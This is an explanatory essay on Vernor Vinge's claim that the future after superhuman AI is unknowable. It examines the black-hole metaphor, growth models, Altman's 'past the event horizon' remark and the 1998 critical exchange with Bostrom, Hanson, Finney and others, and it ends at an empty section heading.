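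These pages show that the future could be hard to imagine, since nobody knows what it would be like to be half of such a merger. They do not show that it would be incomprehensible, because a reader can understand what happened to Anna and Ben and see why it raises a problem. They also do not show that it would be unpredictable. A forecaster could correctly predict every detail of a world of merging minds and still not know whether to call it good. Vinge thought that some moral notions would still apply there, and he mentioned a rule he remembered from Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He also wrote that much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, "need never be lost".

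Vinge called copying and merging "essential features of strong superhumanity", but copying, at least, requires only a mind that runs as software, not a better one. Even a dog's mind could be copied if it ran on a computer. Hutter expects that copying virtual lives would be as cheap as copying any other data, and that this would affect how people value life well before any singularity. Much of the strangeness in this part of the essay could therefore arrive with minds no cleverer than ours.

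The remaining claim is that strongly superhuman minds would have thoughts beyond us. This is the only part of the essay that directly supports reading "unknowable" as incomprehensible, and Vinge supported it with little besides the example of the dog. He ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". Someone in the audience at the panel discussion similarly said that people could no more conceive of an intelligence greater than theirs than a rose bush can understand the deer that is eating it. Moravec gave a practical answer to how anyone would recognise a higher intelligence, which was that "it would beat the pants off of us," for instance in business. That answer is already a forecast, and one can make it without understanding how the machine would win.

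On the same panel, Vinge separated understanding from intelligence. Landis asked how anyone could design something more intelligent than its designer. Vinge replied that perhaps the word "design" had to be weakened, because programmers were beginning to let their tools generate many partial solutions and keep the ones that worked, without understanding each step. According to NASA's transcript, he said that the makers would not understand the final creature even if it had only human intelligence, and that parents do not fully understand their children. But most parents can predict quite well what a child will do at bedtime, so by his own comparison, a creature that its makers do not understand may still be partly predictable.

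### What Vinge predicted anyway

Vinge wrote that hard science-fiction writers, who try to imagine in detail what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable, and in the near future. Because these writers were trying to extend trends they knew, their experience supports reading "unknowable" as "unpredictable", but only to the extent that their difficulties were those of forecasters. The essay also contains many predictions, and the table sorts the main ones by whether they concern the approach to the Singularity or its aftermath.

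| What Vinge expected | When | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | Approach | The steady improvement of computer hardware |
| Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work, and fewer people do anything truly productive | Approach | Software that already did routine mathematics and design |
| No ban succeeds | Approach | Anyone who breaks it gains an economic, military or artistic advantage |
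| The human race may die out | Aftermath | None specific to extinction |
| Minds of about human ability work as components of larger ones | Aftermath | Superhuman systems would still have uses for them |
| Minds communicate at extremely high bandwidth | Aftermath | His conception of strong superhumanity |

Vinge's predictions about the approach to the wall do not contradict his claim that we cannot see past it. They concern human beings and the machines they build, which he never claimed were unknowable. He also gave reasons that a critic can examine. He based his dates largely on the trend in hardware. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. That range is close to Vinge's own, which still had four years left in December 2026. He also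 described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no runaway would follow.

Vinge expected the event to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and perhaps to surprise the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". This unpredictability comes from human ignorance about which experiment will work, since no superhuman mind exists yet when the researchers misjudge their experiment.

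The essay presents the aftermath of the Singularity as unpredictable but also makes predictions about it. Extinction is the easiest entry to reconcile with unpredictability, because Vinge called it only "one possibility" and gave no odds, and someone who thinks the future unpredictable can still list things that might happen. The other two entries are forecasts. He wrote that there "would still be plenty of niches" for automation of about human ability. Some of these minds might only process signals, and others might be very like humans but so single-minded that a psychiatrist of our time would hospitalize them. He also stated flatly that the world after the Singularity "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking". He would have had no grounds for either forecast if the aftermath were strictly unpredictable.

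Vinge wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, and he offered the rise of humankind as one. He also used comparisons with animals for two purposes that are hard to reconcile. He likened the gap between the new regime and the human past to the gap between humans and lower animals, which implies that people should expect not to understand the new regime. But he also used the comparison to predict what might follow, telling readers to consider how humans treat animals if they wanted to know how bad the post-human era could be. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he speculated about software after the Singularity, even though he headed those notes with the image of a tadpole speculating on wetlands management.

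Moravec was much less hesitant. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", a text for one of the symposium's workshops, he described a distant future in which superhuman programs trade discoveries for memory and computing time, and shrink or disappear if they cannot cover their costs. He based this on the assumption that competition would continue. According to the discussion notes in NASA's proceedings, attendees questioned that assumption, asking whether minds beyond human comprehension would keep competitive instincts at all.

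Vinge's answer on the panel was more specific than anything in his essay. He said the first successful robots would probably be competitive, because their makers would have a motive to build them that way, but that there are many styles of Darwinism. Bacteria pass genetic material to one another, so a successful trait can spread without its owner having to outbreed the rest. Competition among minds that share information in this way might look nothing like what an animal would expect. This is a good argument that an obvious method of forecasting could mislead. But it also replaces one expectation about the aftermath with another, so it is a stronger reason to doubt Moravec's picture than to doubt prediction itself.

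### The *Wired* interview

In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote only that the Singularity "may" be a great surprise "and a greater unknown". In the 1995 interview with Kelly, he dropped the qualifications and called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database lists the 1995 statement as a prediction about human-machine interaction.

Vinge gave no new argument for the stronger wording. He said the closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, which he had also used in 1993. Taken literally, "completely unknowable" covers all four readings at once and rules out his own forecast about high-bandwidth minds.

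Other answers in the interview suggest that Vinge did not mean it literally. He thought the Singularity might explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, because civilizations that pass through it may become so weird that nobody can interact with them. For this explanation to work, they must become weird in the same general way, or at least with the same result, which would be a regularity on the far side of the horizon. When Kelly asked where he would go with a round-trip ticket through time, Vinge chose fifty years into the future. The Singularity would have happened by then if he was right, and he expected to come back with information that "might be profitable".

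## Singularity or event horizon: the black-hole comparison

Vinge's best-known image for the arrival of minds greater than ours comes from black holes. His idea has two names taken from them, "singularity" and "event horizon", and many writers treat the two as the same. In physics they are different things, and they limit what an outsider can know in different ways.

### The center and the boundary

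A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can get out, and the event horizon is its boundary. A distant observer can still receive a flash of light from just outside the horizon, but no message of any kind from inside, since nothing travels faster than light.

The singularity, which most diagrams place at the center of the black hole, is where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, stops making predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes it as a breakdown in spacetime. The most common definition relies on paths through spacetime that end. A traveller on such a path would reach its end after a finite time on her own watch, and the theory doesn't describe what happens to her next. Many physicists conclude that general relativity fails there.

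Suppose an astronaut falls into a very large black hole and flashes a lamp at every tick of her watch. A colleague at a safe distance sees the flashes arrive further and further apart, and he never sees the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. She notices nothing unusual as she crosses. Gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of her body, and LibreTexts notes that the difference can tear her apart before she reaches the horizon, but it is small there if the black hole is large enough. Other conditions at the horizon need not be extreme either. For example, a body of water as heavy as a couple of hundred million Suns would lie inside its own horizon at the density of ordinary water.

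The astronaut could not detect with any instrument on board that she had crossed the horizon. Curiel (2018), in *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole*, explains that the horizon depends on which light rays will ever escape, so locating it requires knowledge of the entire future. Matter that falls in later affects where the horizon is now.

An event horizon therefore prevents observation but not prediction. The colleague outside can calculate what happens to the astronaut after she crosses, because the equations still work there. She will move toward the singularity and cannot avoid it, because it lies in her future. He can never check this result, but he has good grounds for it. He can also predict how the black hole will affect nearby stars without knowing what fell into it, since three numbers (its mass, spin and electric charge) completely describe a black hole that has settled down. The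 calculations fail only at the singularity.

Taken literally, the event-horizon comparison is therefore a weaker claim than Vinge's. It means only that no reports can reach us from after the Singularity. That is true of every future date, and forecasters routinely make predictions without such reports.

### What Vinge meant by the word

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the comparison from Vinge's 1983 column, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". For a claim about prediction, the center was a better choice than the event horizon.

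Vinge explained his choice of the word "singularity" in 1998, when he replied to critics' comments on his idea that the economist Robin Hanson had collected. He wrote that he had borrowed the term from general relativity, where it had no doubt come from mathematics. He meant "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary, not a place where anything becomes infinite. This explanation fits his 1987 remark that "new models must be applied", but it doesn't support "completely unknowable", because it assumes that a more complicated description is possible.

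In a further message, which Hanson posted on 19 September 1998, Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would "regard the singularity more properly as a horizon". He meant the ordinary kind of horizon, which moves back as a walker approaches it. Someone whose mind improved along with the technology would always be able to see some distance ahead.

Vinge still preferred "singularity", for two reasons. He thought "horizon" sounded too much like past technological horizons, which flexible human minds had coped with, whereas he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also thought a receding horizon implies one traveller who stays the same person throughout. His earlier examples of the zygote and of merging minds made him doubt that "us" would be the right word for whoever arrived.

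These are reasons to expect a very large change, and perhaps the end of the person who undergoes it, but not to think that the result is unpredictable. The concession also matters more than Vinge suggested, because it makes the barrier depend on the observer. An augmented human might foresee a future that an unaltered one cannot.

### Does anything have to become infinite?

Readers who know the word "singularity" from mathematics may expect some quantity to become infinite. Whether one does depends on how growth feeds on itself. Let x be a measure of technology, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its current size:

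dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. Under this exponential growth, x doubles at regular intervals forever but is finite at every date.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of x, so that twice as much technology brings four times as much growth:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from the start gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, so x = 1/(1/x₀ − kt). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), and x passes every finite value before then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. If k = 0.01 and x₀ = 1, the blow-up occurs at t = 100.

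| t | x when dx/dt = 0.01x | x when dx/dt = 0.01x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no value |

Economists have used the second equation to describe human population. Sandberg sets out a model by Michael Kremer in which more people produce more inventions, and more inventions allow the world to feed more people. These assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to the square of its size. Kremer found that population growth had roughly followed this pattern over a very long period, but it fell below the curve in the 1970s. Extending the curve would have given a date at which population became infinite, but people started having smaller families, which the equation did not include.

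In the 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that a "resistive term", a drag on growth, can always remove such a singularity. For example, if we subtract 0.00001x³ from the right-hand side of the second equation in the table, the curve barely changes at first, and at t = 90 x is 9.8 instead of 10. But x then reaches 500 at about t = 100.5 and never exceeds 1,000. Vinge replied that he would like to see what form the resistance took, since some barriers that look immovable may be misconceptions, but he agreed that his own version did not require anything to be infinite.

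In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) found another obstacle to blow-up when AI systems design their successors. Each round of design takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, at most about 52 fit in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, although it may grow far faster than an exponential.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many would fit into that time. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total has no limit, so infinitely many could not finish by any date. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He also doubts that anyone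 who works with these models expects a real quantity to become infinite.

Vinge's claim doesn't depend on either equation, because it concerns who does the inventing, which a growth curve leaves out. If technology followed the exponential exactly, before and after the first superhuman mind, a forecaster could calculate x for any year and still have no idea which inventions it was made of. The other equation is just as predictable, since it gives an exact value for every moment before t = 100. And if growth slowed down after the change, Vinge could still be right that nobody had foreseen what the new minds would do. The blow-up is useful to him only as an analogy, because it is a point where a simple equation stops working and something outside it takes over.

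### Other names

In the 1998 exchange, the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick brought up Sandberg's distinction between three ideas. In the "transcension", people become something completely different, for instance by copying their minds into computers. The "inflexion point" is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down. The "wall" is another name for the prediction horizon. Vinge replied that the wall was part of what he had wanted to convey.

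After an inflexion point, by contrast, the future should become easier to predict. In the equation Sandberg's later survey gives for it, knowledge X grows toward a ceiling K at the rate r(K − X)X. Growth is fastest at the inflexion point, where X is half of K, and each decade after that brings less change than the one before.

Peter McCluskey, another participant, objected to the word "singularity". He thought that the idea usefully prompted people to expect an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, but that its mathematical associations encouraged some to expect a sudden jump from the bottom of the curve to the top. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked this and agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his term, though he noted that people sometimes connect "transcendence" with religion.

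Alexander Chislenko proposed the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on the observer, can be reached from many directions and keeps moving. He thought most people had already passed theirs, since they had no working model of where their civilization was going. His term fits Vinge's concession about augmented people better than "singularity" does. But it describes a common condition rather than a single historic event, so adopting it means giving up the claim that the arrival of superhuman minds is special.

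By 2007 the image had moved from the center of the black hole to its edge. Yudkowsky (2007), in a post called *Three Major Singularity Schools*, called Vinge's view the "Event Horizon" and gave each of the three senses he distinguished a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies fairly precisely |
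| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds will use their intelligence to make themselves smarter | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

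Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither speed it up nor do anything unexpected with it. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim, because forecasting a surge up to physical limits means predicting what superhuman minds will do.

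The table helps identify what a writer is committed to, but it is a little unfair to Vinge. The strong claim matches his 1995 phrase "completely unknowable." In 1998 he said his intuition still favored the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This milder claim is close to Yudkowsky's core claim.

### "Past the event horizon"

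In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that we were already past the event horizon, that "the takeoff has started", and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (Altman, 2025). An astronaut who had just fallen into a very large black hole could also report that little seemed weird, but so could an astronaut who had never been near one. The lack of weirdness is therefore no evidence that we have crossed an event horizon.

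Altman cannot have meant a limit on foresight, since most of the essay is forecasts. He thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, and that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He did find it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but that would put the limit ten years in the future, and he had said that the horizon was already past.

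Vinge did not mean the failure of a smooth model either. Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is a fair description of exponential growth at every point. At a continuous growth rate of 1 percent per unit of time, the next 100 units always add 172 percent of the present value, and the previous 100 always account for 63 percent of it. Because the curve has the same shape everywhere, it has no special point that could serve as a horizon.

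Fortune (2025) took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On this reading, the phrase is a new name for the start of Good's intelligence explosion and no longer concerns what people can foresee. Altman was more careful, writing that existing tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

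The only part of the metaphor left is the idea that nobody can turn back. Altman gave no argument for this idea, and it fits poorly with his advice. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, which he described as making sure that AI systems act toward what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This advice assumes that people can still choose where the process leads, whereas inside a black hole every path ends at the singularity. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply, accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the default was that it would not. His metaphor supports that criticism, because an astronaut who crosses the horizon without noticing will still die.

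## The 1998 debate over whether the future is unknowable

Vinge's 1998 remarks about the word "singularity" came from a longer exchange, mostly about the claim behind the word. Hanson organized it because he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea critically. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, and Vinge replied to all of them. The argument continued from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, where anyone could join in. Hanson had also invited Good, Moravec, Dyson and Kelly, but none commented.

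*The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments. Vinge wrote that the most frequent criticism in his earlier conversations had been that nobody could build a machine equal to a human. This time it was that he was wrong to call superhumans unknowable. The exchange is a good test of the prediction horizon because many of these critics agreed with Vinge that superhuman minds were likely and disputed only his conclusion.

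Some of them also thought the claim did harm. Broderick quoted Sandberg's complaint that many discussions stopped as soon as someone said we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity. Sandberg compared this to believers ending an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God", and thought it made people feel helpless.

### Bostrom on steering the outcome

In the comment that More and Vita-More reprint, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three meanings of "the singularity". He used "Verticality" for a time when technology develops extremely fast, "Superintelligence" for the creation of superhuman AI, and "Unpredictability" for a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all. If superhuman machines arrived, technology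 developed extremely fast, and an economist correctly forecast the aftermath, then either there was no Singularity or there was one and Vinge misdescribed it. Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

Bostrom also described how some of the three could occur without the others. Nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by today's standards. But people would still need years to design complicated things for it to build, so he did not expect nanotechnology alone to bring a singularity. Vinge agreed, and thought that without superhuman designers the problems would become so complex that progress would level off. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, which partly answers Bostrom's question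 about terminology.

Bostrom's main objection to Unpredictability was practical. Unpredictability holds that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, which is a much stronger claim than that we know little about it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world after it. An engineer who tried to make a machine kind, for example, would have no more reason to expect a kind result than one who tried to make it cruel.

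This argument cannot show that the claim is false, since the future may be beyond our influence. But it does show that the strict claim is hard to follow in practice, and Vinge did not follow it. He told Hanson that speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff, where the passage from human-level to superhuman intelligence is gradual rather than very fast, as in a hard takeoff. That could be true only if some guesses about superhumans are better than others.

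Bostrom's argument also doesn't refute milder claims, because people can steer the future with very little foresight. A doctor who cannot say which of her patients will recover still has good reason to prescribe a drug that raises recoveries from 40 in 100 to 60. Even someone who accepted the strict claim could have a reason to delay the Singularity, because she can foresee ordinary life fairly well for a few years and may prefer it to an outcome she cannot foresee.

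Bostrom thought we could predict some things beyond the Singularity with reasonable confidence. He expected a superhuman mind to start a wave of colonization that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave no reason in his comment, though an obvious one is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. This forecast conflicts with Vinge's 1995 suggestion that we see no aliens because civilizations past the Singularity become too weird to interact with, since even a very weird civilization would be hard to miss if it took over whole star systems. By 1998 Vinge himself preferred another explanation, writing in his reply to the novelist David Brin that intelligence as "a self-lethal adaptation" would explain the apparent absence of aliens better than the Singularity does.

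### Predicting from values

The grocer could expect to lose customers to the new supermarket because she knew what supermarkets want. Bostrom proposed to forecast superhuman minds in a similar way. He called his proposal the track hypothesis, and his reasoning has four steps:

1. Humans will create the first superhuman minds, or will become them, so humans should be able to influence what those minds value.
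2. A superhuman mind will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will give it great power to make the world fit those values.
4. The world will therefore move toward the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the mind values.

Each plausible set of values defines a "track", and once events are on a track they go all the way to its end. Bostrom thought there might be fairly few tracks, because they would correspond to the values that the most influential people probably hold when the first superhuman mind appears. A forecaster who knows the track does not need to know how the mind will reach the end of it. Suppose that a very rich collector wants every surviving copy of a rare stamp. Her neighbor may not know how she will trace the owners or persuade them to sell, but he can predict with fair confidence that she will own most of the stamps in thirty years.

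The argument depends heavily on its first step, because makers may influence a mind's values without controlling them. Bostrom wrote that unintended values would require "a serious mistake", and he treated this as the exception. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible implausible only because it is hard to imagine why anybody would build one. But somebody could build one by accident. If the makers fail to give the machine the values they intended, forecasters can no longer use the makers' values to predict where events are heading.

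The last step also assumes that one set of values wins. If two superhuman minds want different things and neither can defeat the other, they may fight, or bargain and divide the world between them. The result may not be the best possible state by either mind's standards. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent minds competing, but he did not explain why in his comment.

Bostrom acknowledged that a forecaster might know little even after identifying the right track. Someone who knew that the new minds wanted as much pleasure as possible might be unable to work out how they would arrange matter to get it, and could not imagine what the pleasure would feel like. He said that superhumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but that we might still usefully predict many aspects of their behavior. "Unimaginable" would be a better word for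 what he describes, just as the smell of coffee is unimaginable to the woman born without a sense of smell.

The track hypothesis is about a distant end state, so it offers little help in predicting the first ten years after the Singularity. But if the future is strictly unpredictable, the end state must be unpredictable too. If knowing what the minds value gives a forecaster even slightly better odds of predicting the end state, then the future is not strictly unpredictable.

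### Hanson on goldfish

Vinge had compared people faced with superhumans to goldfish faced with people. Hanson asked whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, where no creature can understand another far above it. He argued that the sciences of mind describe intelligence as having many dimensions and distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish are among the restricted systems, and Hanson wrote that they fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstractly.

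Hanson argued that how well one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. It need not be as intelligent as the mind it studies. He noted that even "really stupid" computer programs can take in almost anything if we explain it in enough detail. Because humans have language and a fairly mature science of mind, he thought we could understand much about "quite a diverse zoo of possible minds", including many more capable than ours. The best understanding of the new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us or that we could not develop them ourselves. As an example, he pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers in just a few years.

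Hanson wrote that he could see "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". He thought our vision fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he accepted that the new minds might make the future somewhat harder to foresee.

His argument answers the goldfish example, but it identifies only one ability that separates minds that understand from minds that don't. Humans could lack others without noticing, as a goldfish presumably doesn't notice that it can't think abstractly. List members had already argued about this in July 1998. Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, wrote that insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids, which are tiny infectious strands of genetic material. He thought it presumptuous to assume that no similar increase could put another mind above ours. This comparison makes a higher kind of mind more plausible, but it doesn't show that we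 couldn't understand one, because viroids understand nothing at all and so are no better an example than goldfish.

Kessell-Haak (1998), in a message in the same thread, suggested that chimpanzees make a better comparison than insects, because they have relatively complex social behavior and a simple sense of self. They are also a harder case for Hanson. A chimpanzee at a zoo can learn which keeper brings the fruit and which one is short-tempered, so it understands a little about minds more capable than its own. But it can't be taught why the keepers are on strike over their pensions. If the capacity for abstract thought comes in degrees, humans may have enough of it for some superhuman ideas and too little for others. Hanson would have to reply that general language is a threshold and that any mind past it can be taught the rest, a claim he gave reasons for but did not prove.

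*Incomprehensible Minds*, another post from July, reports a complaint among older scientists of mind that each new generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This may be because people have already found most of the important concepts. Someone who believes in incomprehensible minds must instead say that the important ones are out of our reach. The complaint fits both explanations, since people who can grasp only certain concepts would keep rediscovering them whether or not others exist.

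The "eventually" in Hanson's account of general systems could also be longer than a human lifetime. If a superhuman mind explained one of its inventions in a billion pages, a human who absorbed a page every two minutes would need about 3,800 years without sleep. Hanson answered that any such limit applies only to individuals, because groups already understand things that no single person does. (Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued that companies already count as superhuman minds.) If 100,000 people shared the reading, each would have 10,000 pages, or about eight weeks of full-time work. But this works only if readers can understand their parts separately. Engineers can divide up an airliner this way, with one team for the brakes and another for the wings. A single long argument is much harder to divide, because someone who starts in the middle does not know what the earlier pages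 established.

Another message in the July thread argues that a superintelligence would be understandable in principle, and eventually in detail, but that the details might be obsolete by the time anyone grasped them. It compares this to using an 8086, an old computer chip, to break codes that a far newer chip changes every day. The old chip might eventually break every code, but too late for the messages to be useful as news.

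Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that the future is incomprehensible than against the claim that it is unpredictable. Someone who understands quantum computers thoroughly may have no idea who will sell them in 2050 or what customers will use them for.

### Finney on insects

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, defended prediction without claiming that we would understand superhumans at all. He posted his argument in July and again on 7 September. It begins with the popular idea that a superhuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. Insects don't understand people, so it seems to follow that we can't understand superhumans. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison works only if we replace "understanding" with something insects can do.

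Finney proposed judging a creature's model of the world by how well it predicts at the level of detail it attempts. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its instincts contain such a model, even if the butterfly is no more conscious than a robot. Finney thought this model predicts people quite well. It treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a good policy because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived in close association with humans, often at our expense, without knowing anything about what we think. Finney therefore thought we could expect to draw some simple conclusions about how superhumans will behave, though their mental life may be far beyond anything we can imagine. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example.

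Finney's insect example is the exchange's clearest case of predicting a mind's behavior without understanding it, and it is stronger than he made it out to be. Insects were fleeing large animals long before humans existed, so the same rule worked on humans, a new and much greater kind of mind, the first time insects met them. Forecasters of superhumans hope to find rules that work the same way.

But the rule works only where people behave like other large animals. A butterfly that flees every approaching shape has no defense against a farmer who plows up the meadow where it has laid its eggs, because its model doesn't include farming. Finney said that insects' models capture the aspects of human behavior that insects care about, but they capture only some of them, and the ones they miss can wipe out a local population. His examples are also biased toward success, since fleas and cockroaches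 are among the insects that have benefited most from living with humans.

Chislenko saw a similar problem in human forecasts. Widely published predictions of population or oil prices may be fairly accurate, he wrote, but these numbers no longer reflect the progress of modern civilization. A forecaster of the superhuman world could likewise be right about everything she measured and still miss the most important change. Finney refutes the idea that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but doesn't show how many of our own concerns are like the butterfly's net and how many are like the plow.

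### Vinge's answer

Vinge opened his replies by summarizing his position. He wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He began with these two points because, as he admitted, the scenarios in his various replies were inconsistent with one another.

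The second point is much weaker than his 1995 phrase, "completely unknowable". It compares future progress with past progress, and it is compatible with Bostrom's tracks and Finney's simple conclusions about behavior. But it is still a substantive claim. The message about the old computer chip also notes that people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out. For Vinge to be right, people on the eve of the Singularity must be even less able to predict their future, and the difference must be one of kind.

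In his reply to Hanson, Vinge addressed the goldfish comparison. He accurately summarized Hanson's view as the claim that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in at least a general way, though perhaps slowly. He wrote, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this," but he had an intuition against it and offered several points to support that intuition. He apologized that some of these points depended on assumptions about superhumans, especially on analogies with distributed systems, in which many linked computers share the work. In a post of 7 September, Hanson granted that there might be "styles of cognition possible to higher technologies that are radically different from ours".

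Vinge's apology points to a general problem with arguing for the strong claim. To show that nobody can know what superhumans are like, he had to assume something about what they are like. If we have good grounds for the assumption, we know at least that much about them, and if we don't, the argument is unsupported. Vinge could correctly reply that we might know the broad form of a mind and still have no idea what it will think, but this supports only the milder claim.

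He also gave readers a reason to be somewhat cautious about his intuition. In his reply to Brin, he said he suspected he had been drawn to the subject because he hoped that reasoning about technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denies such a bias is at least self-deceiving.

Vinge's intuition still favored the strong claim, but he wrote that a "more level-headed view of superhumanity", similar to Hanson's, had seemed more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Our own awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in our minds, and we rely on unconscious processes for many things, including creativity. A superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge explained this with Marvin Minsky's theory that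 a mind is a society of many simpler agents. A superhuman's society of agents would be far more complicated than ours and would coordinate vast amounts of information, but the top agent, which makes the decisions, might not seem much deeper than a human.

A nurse with thirty years on the same ward may know that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say what she noticed. Vinge's creature would be like that about nearly everything. People could talk with it, follow its decisions and perhaps get to know its character, so they might predict fairly well how it would act in familiar situations. They still could not predict its discoveries, because those would come from processes that even the creature was not aware of. The picture makes a superhuman much easier to imagine, and Vinge could accept it with little change to his claim, which had always been about who does the inventing.

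He also attached an essay he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, and called it one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley to acknowledge the joke. In the essay, Vinge wrote that the world after humans lose their leading role is "beyond human knowing", because the major players will be like gods compared to us, but he then described that world in some detail. He imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds would form to work on a very hard problem and later break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. They would compete as bacteria and corporations do, by passing knowledge around, so the losers would go on taking part.

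Vinge wrote in the essay that people who reason from how humans treat animals, as he had in 1993, have much to fear, but that bacteria and corporations are much more appropriate models. His reason was that fast links would lower the barriers between one self and another, which is again an assumption about the form of the new minds. The two comparisons lead to nearly opposite forecasts. This is better evidence for his mild claim than the goldfish is, because a careful forecaster tried to see past the horizon and got different answers.

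Some of Vinge's other replies also contain forecasts. He recalled once claiming that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He now accepted that this went too far, because Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, had given examples of clear goals that no mind could attain.

Vinge was more definite about signs that people might see before the event. In his reply to Max More, who doubted that superhuman machines would quickly follow human-level ones, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why no Singularity had happened. They might cite his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows at most with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power adds no more than the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, and he admitted that his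 statement of it gave no way to measure effectiveness. But he thought people could look for evidence in how software was developed. If programmers kept to deterministic engineering and large systems kept failing, he would bet that the law held. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming.

### What was left to dispute

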